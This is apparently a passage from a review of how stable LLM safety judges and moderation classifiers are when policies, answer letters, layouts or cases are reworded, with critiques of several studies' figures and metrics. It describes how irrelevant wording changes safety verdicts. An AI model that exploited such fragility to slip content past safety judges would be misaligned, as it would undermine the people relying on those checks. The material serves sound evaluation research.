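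### The rule left the choice open

He and colleagues start from the view, common among judges and legal scholars, that applying a text to particular facts always involves interpretation. They gave GPT-4 the role of an elevator operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. After hearing that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, the model locked a couple in the elevator for their own safety. When told later that time had passed, it released them because longer confinement might do more harm than good. The law does not specify how to weigh the harm of confinement against the risk of infection, so the model had to choose.

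He and colleagues call an interpretation reasonable if it relies on the text, has a legal or practical justification and contains no contradictions. If reasonable interpretations lead to different verdicts, the rule is underspecified for that case. For example, if the harbor post didn't mention the tide, two readers could reach different verdicts without either making a mistake. A textualist, who follows the ordinary meaning of the words, might allow the post because a three-meter jump into water isn't obviously a "dangerous stunt". A purposivist, who asks what the rule is for, might remove it because readers could copy the jump in shallow water.

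Vagueness can also be useful. Legislators who disagree about details can still pass a broadly worded law, and such a law can cover situations nobody foresaw. A platform that bans "dangerous" stunts doesn't have to list every possible stunt.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, examine when this freedom to choose is legitimate for people and models that pick the better of two answers under a list of principles. If at least one principle favors an answer and none opposes it, the principles are in consensus, and choosing the other answer is arbitrary. If principles conflict, the person or model has to decide which matters more. For example, "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful, while "See a doctor" better follows a principle of referring people to experts. If no principle favors either answer, the list can't justify the choice.

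In two datasets used for safety training, principles conflicted on 15 to 20 percent of the answer pairs. When there was a consensus among the principles and human annotators had a preference, the annotators went against the consensus on 14 to 29 percent of pairs, depending on the dataset and on what they were asked to judge. These last figures may overstate human arbitrariness, because GPT-4o decided which answer each principle favored, and some of the disagreements may come from its misreadings.

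A consistent verdict can therefore hide a choice between principles. If a model always prefers "See a doctor", its operator sees perfect consistency and may never notice that the model ranks referral above helpfulness. Buyl and colleagues want developers to document such choices and let people review them.

### Does an unclear rule excuse unequal treatment?

Suppose two users describe the same harbor jump without mentioning the tide. One writes "Jumped off the wall" and the other "Leapt from the wall", and the model allows the first post and removes the second. The rule is unclear enough to justify either verdict on a single post, but the textualist would allow both posts and the purposivist would remove both. No single reading of "dangerous" supports allowing one and removing the other, because the choice between "jumped" and "leapt" has no bearing on danger.

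Disagreement between people explains why an ambiguous case is hard, but it doesn't make an irrelevant word a good reason for the verdict. Neither He and colleagues nor Buyl and colleagues claim that it does. Buyl and colleagues cite the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart for the principle that similar cases demand similar treatment, and argue that discretion should produce consistency. Weng and colleagues are more lenient than their measuring-instrument argument suggests, because they classify flips on ambiguous cases as "explainable" even when the rewrite is equivalent.

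The best objection comes from ordinary moderation. If one moderator reads the rule narrowly and another reads it broadly, two users may get different verdicts even though neither moderator has made a mistake. He and colleagues model a language model similarly, as drawing one of several reasonable interpretations each time it judges a case. Each verdict is then defensible. But the operator can ask two moderators to agree on a reading, and can expect a single system to keep to one. The concession by Gomez and colleagues doesn't justify the unequal verdicts either. Saying that the model read the rule broadly because the post contained the word "leapt" explains the verdict but doesn't justify it to the second user.

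If a platform applies one wording of a rule to everyone, all users face the same standard, even if another wording would have changed some verdicts. The objection is then that a choice of synonym unintentionally decided which posts stay up. Users are treated unequally only if the wording differs between them or changes over time.

### Fixed answers, abstention and referral

An operator could settle unclear cases with a fixed answer, such as "when in doubt, allow." This is simple and predictable, and if the model follows it, the two harbor posts get the same verdict. But it makes one kind of mistake more likely, and the model still has to be consistent about which cases it treats as unclear. A fixed answer is easier to defend when the operator writes it into the policy, where users can see and challenge it, than when it is an unexamined tendency of the model.

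Clarifying the rule can increase agreement further, but it may also change the rule's meaning. He and colleagues started with a principle that required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty, and revised it to forbid responses that "promote or condone" them. The simulated interpreters agreed far more often under the new text. But a response that doesn't mention cruelty satisfies the new version and arguably fails the old one. Agreement among interpreters therefore doesn't guarantee that they have followed the rulemaker's intent.

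Abstention means the model returns "unclear" instead of choosing. Suppose the software does this whenever the probability of "remove" lies between 0.3 and 0.7. If a rewording moves the harbor post from 0.45 to 0.52, the answer stays "unclear". A model forced to choose the likelier verdict would have switched from "allow" to "remove". But another post that moves from 0.69 to 0.72 switches from "unclear" to "remove". Abstention replaces one boundary with two, although crossing either usually has milder consequences. Abstaining also isn't neutral, since the platform has to leave the post up or hide it in the meantime.

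When the model abstains, the operator can refer the case to a person, and both Gomez and colleagues and Buyl and colleagues call for human review. A moderator can give reasons and answer for the decision. Referral doesn't ensure consistency, though, because informed people disagree on unclear cases, so the verdict may depend on which moderator is on duty. Courts reduce this problem by following earlier rulings. A platform could do something similar by recording the moderators' decision on the harbor post and applying it to equivalent posts.

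For recurring unclear cases, referral followed by a written clarification seems the best response, because it settles the question once and openly. For rare ones, an announced default may be enough. A benchmark has no moderator to refer cases to, but its designers can report unclear cases separately instead of labeling every one "safe" or "unsafe".

All of this depends on identifying the unclear cases, and a model's changed verdicts don't do that reliably. A model that always reads "dangerous" narrowly will give consistent verdicts on posts that divide moderators, while another may change its verdict on posts that every moderator would remove. Identifying the unclear cases therefore requires people's judgments about them.

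### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about excess flips.

| Explanation | Cases on which people agree | Cases on which people disagree | After the rule is clarified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | Excess flips remain | Excess flips remain | Flips on clear cases continue |
| Faulty test | No excess after the tester corrects for noise, poor parsing and rewrites that aren't equivalent, and uses a capable model | No excess after the same corrections | No excess to reduce |
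| Unclear rule | Few or no excess flips | Excess flips gather here | Flips on previously unclear cases shrink |

Excess flips on clear cases are the best evidence of model error, provided that the rewrites are equivalent and the program reads the answers correctly. Finding most flips on unclear cases is weaker evidence that the rule is the cause. Suppose an irrelevant change in wording lowers the model's log-odds of "allow" over "remove" by 0.4. On an unclear post, this could reduce the probability of "allow" from 0.55 to 0.45 and reverse the likelier verdict. On a clear post, the same change would reduce it only from 0.99 to about 0.985. Most flips would then occur on unclear cases, even though irrelevant wording caused all of them.

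Clarifying the rule would also reduce these flips by moving the probabilities away from one half, so a drop in flips doesn't prove that the model had been switching between reasonable readings. The tester can learn more by clarifying the rule in two opposite directions. One version might treat a jump as dangerous only if the post mentions a specific hazard, and the other might treat every jump as dangerous unless the post states that the water is deep. If the model understands the clarifications, it should allow the harbor post that doesn't mention the tide under every wording of the first version and remove it under every wording of the second. Flips that persist under both versions suggest that the model is making errors.

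Different explanations can apply to different cases in the same test. A model may change its verdict on the low-tide post, which the rule plainly covers, because of an irrelevant word. It may change its verdict on the post without a tide because "dangerous" has two reasonable readings and the wording determines which one it applies. On a third post, the verdict may only appear to change because the program parsed an answer incorrectly. An overall excess flip rate combines all of these, so a tester has to check the rewrites and the parsing first, then report clear and unclear cases separately.

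## Rewording and reformatting the policy prompt

Operators often edit their policies, and many of the edits aren't meant to change what the policy forbids. For example, a lawyer might move an exception to the front of a clause, or an engineer might turn a paragraph into a bulleted list. Weng and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether such edits change verdicts, keeping each case fixed and changing only the policy.

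### Five kinds of rewrite

The cases were records of AI agents at work, 300 from ASSEBench and 200 from another benchmark, R-Judge. Half of the ASSEBench cases were ambiguous, compared with about 10 percent of that benchmark as a whole, so averages over the sample give ambiguous cases extra weight. Under the policy, the judge had to answer "unsafe" if the agent did any of six things, such as helping with illegal activity or sharing user data without authorization.

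Four small, inexpensive models acted as judges. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500 cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 judged 200 each, and Gemini 3 Flash judged 300, with usable results on 245. The researchers also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 200 cases to see whether a much more capable model does better.

For each case, a model that wasn't being tested rewrote the policy in five ways. Suppose the stunt rule has an exception: "Remove posts that encourage dangerous stunts, unless a trained performer did the stunt under supervision." The five kinds of rewrite would look roughly like this.

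| Kind of rewrite | The stunt rule afterwards | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | "Posts that encourage dangerous stunts must be removed, unless a trained performer did the stunt under supervision." | Yes |
| Synonyms | "Take down posts that encourage hazardous stunts, unless a trained performer did the stunt under supervision." | Yes |
| Exceptions first | "Exempt: stunts that a trained performer did under supervision. Remove all other posts that encourage dangerous stunts." | Yes |
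| Weaker obligation | "Posts that encourage dangerous stunts should generally come down, unless a trained performer did the stunt under supervision." | No |
| Safe conduct first | "A post about a stunt is fine if it encourages nothing dangerous. Encouraging a dangerous stunt breaks the rule, unless a trained performer did it under supervision." | Not quite, because it favors "allow" when the evidence is incomplete |

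Each judge received the original policy three times and each rewrite once, all at temperature zero. The researchers regenerated any equivalent rewrite that failed the annotators' check.

The paper's account of this check is hard to follow. It describes 500 annotated pairs across all five kinds of rewrite, but also states that every equivalent rewrite in the main analysis passed. With three equivalent rewrites for each of 500 cases, that would be 1,500 pairs to check. Both statements can be true only if the annotators rated many more pairs in later rounds or if many cases shared a rewrite.

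### How many verdicts changed

The table gives excess flip rates in percentage points for the equivalent rewrites. The last column instead gives the raw share of verdicts that changed when the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one.

| Judge | Rerun noise | Syntax | Synonyms | Exceptions first | All three | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 61.5% |
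| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0% |

Equivalent rewrites changed between 1.1 and 7.6 percent of the four small judges' verdicts, beyond the changes expected from rerunning the same prompt. The result for GPT-5.4-mini could be chance, but the other three are statistically significant. Weng and colleagues had decided before the test that a difference of 5 percentage points would matter in practice, and only Gemini 3 Flash exceeded that overall.

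Moving the exceptions to the front was the most harmful change for every small judge except Gemini. The paper's abstract gives the resulting 9.1 points for DeepSeek V3.2 as the maximum, but Gemini's 10.4 points under syntax rewrites is higher.

In one ASSEBench record, an agent republished a copyrighted article it had found on a public health website, and both human labels are "safe". DeepSeek V3.2 answered "safe" in all three runs with the original policy and again after the syntax rewrite, but "unsafe" after the synonym rewrite and when the exceptions came first. In the latter case, its explanation cited the ban on sharing private information without authorization, even though the article was public. The researchers suspect that an exception about authorization at the top of the policy prompts the judge to look for missing authorization. The explanation fits that idea but doesn't establish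 it, because the reason a model gives for a verdict may not be what caused it.

The excess flip rate of −0.8 points for GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain than it looks, because the researchers compared each rewrite with the majority of the three original runs but measured noise between single runs. When one of the three runs gives a different decision, two of the three pairs disagree, but only one run in three differs from the majority. Rerun noise measured against the majority is therefore between half the published figure and all of it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that is about 3.2 to 6.3 percent, which puts the excess flip rate between −0.8 and about 2.4 points. The same correction could raise the excess for GPT-5.4-mini from 1.1 points to as much as 4.5. GPT-5.6 Sol may well be unaffected by rewording, but 200 cases and this way of subtracting noise can't rule out a small effect.

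Weng and colleagues also repeated the test three times: once in full at a later date, when providers might have updated their models; once on 150 cases from a third benchmark, ATBench; and once with a second safety policy that had a different structure. The table gives the excess flip rate over all equivalent rewrites, in points.

| Judge | First run | Later run | ATBench | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
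| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1 | 1.9 | −0.9 | 6.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

DeepSeek V3.2 stays between 3 and 4.3 points throughout, and it responds to moved exceptions each time, by 9.5 points in the later run, 4.1 on ATBench and 7.2 under the second policy. The other judges vary much more. GPT-5.4-mini looks like the steadiest judge under one policy and the least steady under the other. Gemini's response to syntax rewrites, the largest effect in the first run, fell from 10.4 points to 2.1 in the later one. A judge that did well on somebody else's policy may therefore not do as well on an operator's own, and the researchers recommend testing each judge on the policy it will apply.

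In these tests, equivalent rewrites of the policy prompt changed a few verdicts in every hundred for small judges, and the number depended on the policy and the date. Most verdicts stayed the same, but that rate would change many decisions on a platform that handles millions of posts.

### Do judges react to real and cosmetic changes alike?

Weng and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that judges react to meaningful shifts and to cosmetic rewrites "with comparable strength", but their own figures contradict it. Switching from a strict to a lenient policy changed 32 to 71 percent of verdicts. That is about 5 times the excess flip rate under equivalent rewrites for Gemini 3 Flash, 9 times for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20 times for DeepSeek V3.2 and 56 times for GPT-5.4-mini. Even compared with the equivalent rewrite that affected each judge most, the switch changed 3 to 23 times as many verdicts.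 GPT-5.6 Sol changed 59 percent of its verdicts after the switch and showed no excess flips under equivalent rewrites, which is close to what the researchers ask of a good judge.

For all four small judges, moving the exceptions changed more verdicts than weakening "must not" to "should avoid". For DeepSeek V3.2, the figures were 9.1 and −2.5 points, respectively. An operator would want the opposite, since only the weaker wording changes what the policy requires. But nobody knows how many verdicts it should have changed. The weaker wording matters only in borderline cases, and the annotators judged that 30 percent of the rewrites meant to change the policy's meaning hadn't done so.

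A judge that changes many verdicts when the policy switches from strict to lenient isn't always changing the right ones. If the judges had applied the two policies as ASSEBench's human labelers applied their strict and lenient standards, they would have changed their verdicts on ambiguous cases and kept them on clear ones. Instead, GPT-5.4-mini changed 59 percent of its verdicts on clear cases and 70 percent on ambiguous ones. Of its 123 changes, 88 were on clear cases. DeepSeek V3.2 changed 68 percent on clear cases and 78 percent on ambiguous ones.

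The benchmark's two standards differ in text from the two policies, so some of these changes may be legitimate. But the pattern suggests the judges mostly followed the instruction about what to answer when in doubt, and treated cases as doubtful more often than people did.

### Flips on clear cases

The excess flips weren't concentrated in ambiguous cases, as would be expected if unclear rules caused them. The excess flip rate was 2.7 points on clear cases and 3.8 on ambiguous ones for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3 and 4.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 3.7 and 3.3 for DeepSeek V3.2. Gemini 3 Flash had an excess of 6.5 points on clear cases when the researchers left out its unreadable answers. All four results on clear cases are statistically significant, and they are the study's best evidence that some flips are plain errors by the model.

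The similar rates on clear and ambiguous cases are a little surprising, because even an irrelevant nudge should reverse more verdicts where the model is uncertain. The label "ambiguous" means that two human standards gave different results on a case, and those are probably not the cases on which these judges are uncertain.

The researchers give more prominence to the share of all flips, across the five kinds of rewrite, that they call unreasonable. These are flips on clear cases under equivalent rewrites. The share is 18 percent for GPT-5.4-mini, 29 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, 31 percent for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and 43 percent for DeepSeek V3.2.

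This share includes flips from rerun noise. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 each judged 100 clear and 50 ambiguous ASSEBench cases, and three of the five rewrites were equivalent. On those cases, a judge whose flips all came from noise that affected every comparison equally would have an "unreasonable" share of 40 percent (two thirds of three fifths) without reacting to wording at all. GPT-5.6 Sol judged cases sampled in the same way, and its share of 31 percent is below that. GPT-5.4-mini judged 150 clear and 150 ambiguous cases, which lowers the expected share to 30 percent and gives it an advantage over the other models.

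Real noise is probably lower on clear cases than on ambiguous ones, which would lower all of these expected shares. The excess flip rate on clear cases can separate a judge that reacts to wording from one that is just noisy, which the share can't do. The researchers had already calculated that rate for the four small judges.

### The Policy Invariance Score

Weng and colleagues combine their results into one number between 0 and 1, the Policy Invariance Score:

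score = 1 − 5 × (0.4 × *E* + 0.3 × (1 − *D*) + 0.3 × *U*), or 0 if this is negative

*E* is the excess flip rate under equivalent rewrites, with negative values set to zero. *D* is the share of strict-to-lenient flips that go in the expected direction, from unsafe to safe. *U* is the share of flips that the researchers call unreasonable. The scores are 0.70 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.54 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.47 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for DeepSeek V3.2. Gemini 3 Flash scores between 0.03 and 0.41, depending on how the researchers count its unreadable answers. They call a judge "robust" at 0.8 or above and "unreliable" below 0.4.

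The factor of 5 has no independent meaning, as the researchers chose it so that the worst result would land near zero. With a factor of 1, the scores would run from about 0.81 to 0.94 and every judge would count as "robust". The order of the judges would stay the same, but the paper's claim that they differ "by more than a factor of 20" comes from dividing 0.70 by 0.03, and with a factor of 1 that ratio would be less than 1.2.

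The larger problem is *U*. GPT-5.6 Sol has *E* = 0 after clipping and *D* = 1, so its deduction is 5 × 0.3 × 0.31 = 0.465, which leaves 0.54 after rounding. Its "fragile" label therefore depends entirely on *U*. For GPT-5.4-mini, *U* accounts for almost 90% of the deduction.

Because *U* is a share, the score can also rank a steadier judge below a less steady one. With 150 cases and five rewrites each, there are 750 comparisons. If a judge never varies on identical prompts and flips only once in those comparisons, on a clear case under an equivalent rewrite, its *U* is 100 percent and its score is 0. A second judge, also without rerun noise, flips on 10 percent of all comparisons, spread evenly over the cases described above. It has *E* = 0.10 and *U* = 0.40, and it scores 0.20. A judge can also raise its score by flipping more often under the weakened policy, because these flips enlarge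 the denominator of *U* and don't count toward *E*.

The second term, *D*, measures the direction of the strict-to-lenient flips but not their number, so a judge that almost ignores the policy can get the maximum score by changing one verdict in the right direction. All five judges scored 0.99 or 1.00 on *D*, so it hardly affects the ranking.

Weng and colleagues checked whether the ranking depends on their weights by drawing 2,000 random sets of weights, and GPT-5.4-mini came first in nearly every draw. This check changed the weight of each term but not the definition of *U*. Under their second policy, DeepSeek V3.2 has the highest score, 0.66. Its score under the first policy rose from 0.28 to 0.48 in the later run.

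A simple fix is to replace *U* with the excess flip rate on clear cases. With the same weights and factor of 5, the scores become 0.93 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.88 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.87 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.75 for Gemini 3 Flash without its unreadable answers. These scores are much closer together, though Gemini still comes last. An operator is better off reading the separate figures, which the researchers also publish in a template called a Judge Card. The card records the model version, the date, the number of reruns and the rule for extracting verdicts. The date may be the most useful entry because the results changed so much between runs.

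### Swapping the answer letters

Many prompts ask for a letter instead of a word, such as (A) for "flag" and (B) for "do not flag". Which letter stands for which verdict has nothing to do with the policy. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tests whether it affects a model's decisions. The benchmark combines about 1,400 items from seven existing safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful, and asks a model to flag each item or let it pass.

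Hu measures the direction of a model's errors as its false-alarm rate (harmless items flagged) minus its miss rate (harmful items passed). Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85 percent of the harmless items, while OLMo 2 7B missed 54 percent of the harmful ones. To see whether these tendencies depend on the prompt, Hu ran four models on three of the benchmarks with the letters swapped, and separately with the instruction reworded. The table shows the direction of error in percentage points, averaged over the three benchmarks. Positive numbers mean a model flags too much, and negative numbers mean it flags too little.

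| Model | Original prompt | Letters exchanged | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +81 | +26 | +53 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +22 | −17 | +27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −10 | −6 | −11 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −37 | +24 | −14 |

Swapping the letters A and B reversed the direction of error in 4 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two for Gemma and two for OLMo. On a benchmark of everyday moral judgments, OLMo went from flagging 3 percent of the acceptable actions to flagging 73 percent, and from missing 80 percent of the wrong ones to missing 2 percent, so at least 70 percent of its verdicts changed. Llama and Gemma flagged less when "flag" moved from A to B, as if they favored A, while OLMo favored B on two of the three benchmarks. The swap may also have changed which option came first, so the models may have favored a position instead of a letter.

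Rewording the instruction reversed the direction in only 1 of 12 combinations, which Hu presents as reassuring, but direction is a coarse measure. On XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, Llama flagged 97 percent of the harmless requests under the original wording and 49 percent under the new one. It leans toward flagging in both cases, yet at least 48 percent of the harmless requests got a different verdict. Random variation between runs can't explain this, because the error rates barely moved when Hu repeated the runs with other random seeds. A change of meaning might explain part of it, since Hu doesn't report having annotators check that the two instructions were equivalent.

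These effects are far larger than any that Weng and colleagues found, but the models tested are small and date from 2024. Hu also scored two OpenAI models on the benchmark but left them out of the prompt test. A tester who has to use letters can detect the problem by running every case under both assignments and comparing the verdicts, which doubles the number of calls.

### Layout and output format

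Research on prompt layout first measured its effect on accuracy. FormatSpread, a procedure that Sclar, Choi and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps a prompt's words and varies its separators, spacing, capitalization and option numbering. The widest spread they found across tasks and formats was 76 accuracy points, for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with a few solved examples in its prompt. That model is now several generations old, and the tasks were general language tasks that did not involve written policies. The result shows that layout can matter a great deal, but not how much it matters for a current judge.

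In a later study, *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) changed how a prompt looked and examined which label models chose separately from whether they followed the output format. They gave eight small open models 4,000 short news items to sort into four categories. Each answer had to be a JSON object, a structured format that programs can read, with the category, a short quotation from the item and three key phrases. They wrote the instructions in four versions that differed in wording, headings and the order of some parts, and ran each version three times.

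A program could extract valid JSON from 99 percent of Qwen2.5 7B's answers under the original prompt, but from 31, 98 and 31 percent under the second, third and fourth versions. Even so, the model's category under each new version matched its original one 94 to 95 percent of the time. Llama 3 8B's rate of valid JSON fell from 95 percent to 15 percent under one version and 28 percent under another, while its categories matched in 83 and 92 percent of cases. Five of the other six models kept their format fairly well. The exception, Olmo 3 7B, was erratic even on repeated runs of the same prompt, so its figures can't isolate the effect of wording.

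Maiti and Chowdhury also report an "execution agreement" rate, which they define as the share of items on which both answers are fully valid, meaning that they meet every requirement. This rate is better ignored because the reported numbers don't match the definition. For Qwen2.5 7B, fewer than 1 percent of the answers under the second version were fully valid, so the rate can't exceed 1 percent, but the paper reports 16 percent.

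Rewording the prompt also changed some of the categories. Qwen2.5 7B gave the same category in all three runs of the original prompt for 97.7 percent of the items, so any two of those runs differed on at most 2.3 percent. Rewording changed the category for 4.6 to 5.9 percent of the items, which is at least 2.3 to 3.6 points more. This excess is of the same order of magnitude as the excess flip rates of the small safety judges, even though the task here is easier.

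A broken format can do an operator as much harm as a changed verdict. If the operator's software leaves a post up whenever it can't read the answer, posts the model classified for removal will stay up. Many providers offer a setting meant to force valid JSON, but Weng and colleagues didn't use it because support differs between providers. Gemini 3 Flash accepted the setting but still returned ordinary prose, so operators should test the setting before relying on it.

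### Text that has nothing to do with the case

Policies in real use accumulate text that isn't policy, such as version numbers, review dates and committee notes. When Weng and colleagues added such text, between 2.5 and 10.5 percent of verdicts changed. After subtracting rerun noise, the change was about 4 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini, 3 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1 for Gemini 3 Flash and zero for DeepSeek V3.2. Of the 43 verdicts that changed, 35 went from safe to unsafe. The researchers suggest that official-looking details make a policy seem stricter.

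In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) studied irrelevant text on a larger scale, using exam and factual questions instead of policies. They put about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words made of random letters in front of each question. They asked every question 20 times without this text and 20 times with it, using ten different blocks of nonsense. A second model graded the answers.

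Average accuracy barely changed, moving by at most 0.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 for GPT-5.4 on any of four benchmarks. But some questions became much harder for a model and others much easier. The researchers measure this with the average size of the change per question, up or down, and the average drop in accuracy among the tenth of questions with the largest drops. The table gives both in percentage points for MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

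| Model | Accuracy without the nonsense | Change in accuracy | Average size of change per question | Loss on the worst-hit tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

In the most striking row, GPT-4.1's accuracy didn't change, but its chance of a correct answer fell by almost 20 points on the worst-hit tenth of the questions. Picking the worst tenth after seeing the results will show a loss even if the nonsense has no effect, because some questions always do worse by chance. The researchers therefore used only the runs without the nonsense to estimate how large both measures would be from chance alone, and the table shows the figures after subtracting that estimate.

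Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict which questions' results would change. The questions that changed for one model were almost no help in predicting those that changed for another, because the correlation between models on MMLU-Pro was 0.00. Three other models flagged unclear questions, but these were no more likely to change than the rest. The only useful predictor was the model's own uncertainty, measured by how often its answers to a question varied between right and wrong without the nonsense. Results changed more on uncertain questions, with a modest correlation of 0.21, but uncertainty didn't predict whether they would get better or worse.

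The safety judges also tended to flip on different cases. For any two of them, the cases on which both flipped made up less than 20 percent of the cases on which either did, so a platform can't find its fragile cases by testing another company's model. But if judges fail on different cases, a majority vote among several should flip less often than any one of them. Weng and colleagues show that if three judges flip independently, each with probability *u*, the majority flips with probability at most 3*u*². They set *u* to 0.35, based on the "unreasonable" shares, and get a limit of 37 percent, which is higher than the rate they assume for a single judge. But the "unreasonable" shares are shares of flips, so they can't be used as the probability that a judge flips. With a flip rate of 10 percent on clear cases, the limit is 3 percent. Whether real judges are independent enough to come near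 that limit has not been tested.

These results come from exam questions rather than policy decisions, and most of the models answered without reasoning first. More reasoning reduced the instability but didn't eliminate it. Still, the results match what Palla and colleagues saw with playlist requests, where equally accurate prompts gave different verdicts.

### What better scoring removes

Hua and colleagues object that crude scoring creates most of the apparent sensitivity to prompts, but their objection applies to some of the results above more than others.

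This point applies most to accuracy spreads like those from FormatSpread, because a new layout can change the form of a correct answer. The news-sorting experiment supports Hua and colleagues, since the categories stayed largely the same while the answer format broke down. A tester who counted every unreadable answer as a wrong category would have reported a very large sensitivity to wording. The excess flip rate of 26.6 points for Gemini 3 Flash counts unreadable answers as flips, so it has the same weakness as a measure of judgment, though it remains a fair measure of how often an operator would face an unusable answer.

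The other excess flip rates remain valid. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 returned a readable "safe" or "unsafe" every time, so better scoring could not turn their flips into agreement. In Hu's benchmark, the models answered with a letter, which needs no interpretation, and only 2 of 8,388 answers were unreadable. The large changes when the letters were exchanged are therefore changes in what the models chose. The experiments with nonsense text already used a language model as grader, as Hua and colleagues recommend, and single answers still changed. The grader could make mistakes, but the correction for chance covers those that occur equally often with and without the nonsense.

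Hua and colleagues expected paraphrasing to matter little, and the evidence from stronger models mostly supports this. Equivalent rewrites had little or no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the models that answered without reasoning, GPT-5.5 was the steadiest when nonsense preceded the question, but it still lost 10 points on the most affected tenth of the exam questions.

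## Rewording a case or changing one fact in it

An operator can set the wording of a policy, but users write the posts. One user may describe a jump from the harbor wall in slang and another in formal English, while a third mentions a detail that makes the same jump dangerous. To test how a model handles these differences, a tester edits the case and keeps the rule and the rest of the prompt the same. Weng and colleagues instead kept the cases the same and replaced a strict policy with a lenient one.

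### Writing and checking rewrites of a case

If a tester simply asks a model to paraphrase a post, the tester can't tell which change affected the verdict. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore allowed only one kind of change per request. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 each wrote up to five rewrites of a sentence, in order of preference. Two people checked whether each of the 4,452 rewrites made only the permitted change, kept the meaning and sounded natural, and a third person broke ties.

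Because human checking is slow, the researchers also built automatic filters from grammar taggers, style classifiers and scores for similarity and naturalness. The table shows the five kinds of change, applied to the harbor post where possible. Agreement is measured with Cohen's kappa, the version of kappa for two annotators, and is listed first for GPT-4o's rewrites and then for DeepSeek's. Among rewrites that passed the filter, the last column gives the share that people had also accepted.

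| Kind of change | Example | Agreement between annotators | Accepted by people after passing the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | "Jumped from the 3-meter harbor wall" | 0.76 and 0.92 | 89% |
| Synonyms | "Leapt off the 3-meter harbor wall" | 0.23 and 0.16 | 67% |
| Active to passive | "It should be tried by all of you!" | 0.51 and 0.33 | 43% |
| Formal style | "I encourage everyone to try it." | 0.79 and 0.75 | 93% |
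| African American English | "They walking too fast" for "They are walking too fast" | 0.45 and 0.59 | 83% |

The models did worst at switching between active and passive voice. Only 33 percent of GPT-4o's attempts and 39 percent of DeepSeek's were valid, and people had rejected more than half of the attempts that passed the filter. The researchers tuned the filters on the same human judgments, so the filters may do worse on new text. Asking for several candidates helps. Only 62 percent of synonym rewrites were valid, but 98 percent of sentences had at least one valid synonym rewrite.

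The formal rewrite of the harbor post uses the rule's own word, "encourage," so the model no longer has to work out that "You should all try it" is encouragement. These checks can miss that problem. A tester should keep the rule's vocabulary out of the rewritten case or report such rewrites separately. Similarity scores can also miss a changed fact. "High tide" and "low tide" differ by one word, so a filter that accepts any sufficiently similar text would probably accept swapping them, even though the swap ought to reverse the verdict.

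When no candidate passed the filter, Chataigner and colleagues kept the original sentence. In a test of flip rates, this would be a mistake because the model would judge the same text twice and the pair would count as consistent. The tester should drop such pairs and report how many were dropped.

The researchers used their rewrites to audit nine small open models on multiple-choice questions, comparing accuracy rather than individual answers. On BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, accuracy averaged over the five kinds of rewrite changed by at most 1.2 percent of its original value, but individual effects were larger and went in opposite directions. When the voice changed, the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B, the best of the nine, fell by 7.3 percent on questions about disability and rose by 3.1 percent on questions about sexual orientation. Reporting each kind of rewrite separately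 is therefore worthwhile.

### How often rewording changes the answer

Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, directly counted changed answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote 200 opinion questions on subjects such as technology and public policy, with five paraphrases of each. One of the researchers checked the paraphrases and adjusted about 7 percent of them. Five models then answered "Yes," "No" or "Neither" at temperature zero.

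On average, about 91 percent of DeepSeek Reasoner's answers to the paraphrases of a question matched its most common answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about 90 percent, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were less consistent. Even with an average of 91 percent, between 15 and 45 percent of the questions received at least one answer that differed from the most common one. The range depends on how the answers split, since 20 percent differ when one answer in five dissents and 60 percent differ when the split is two, two and one.

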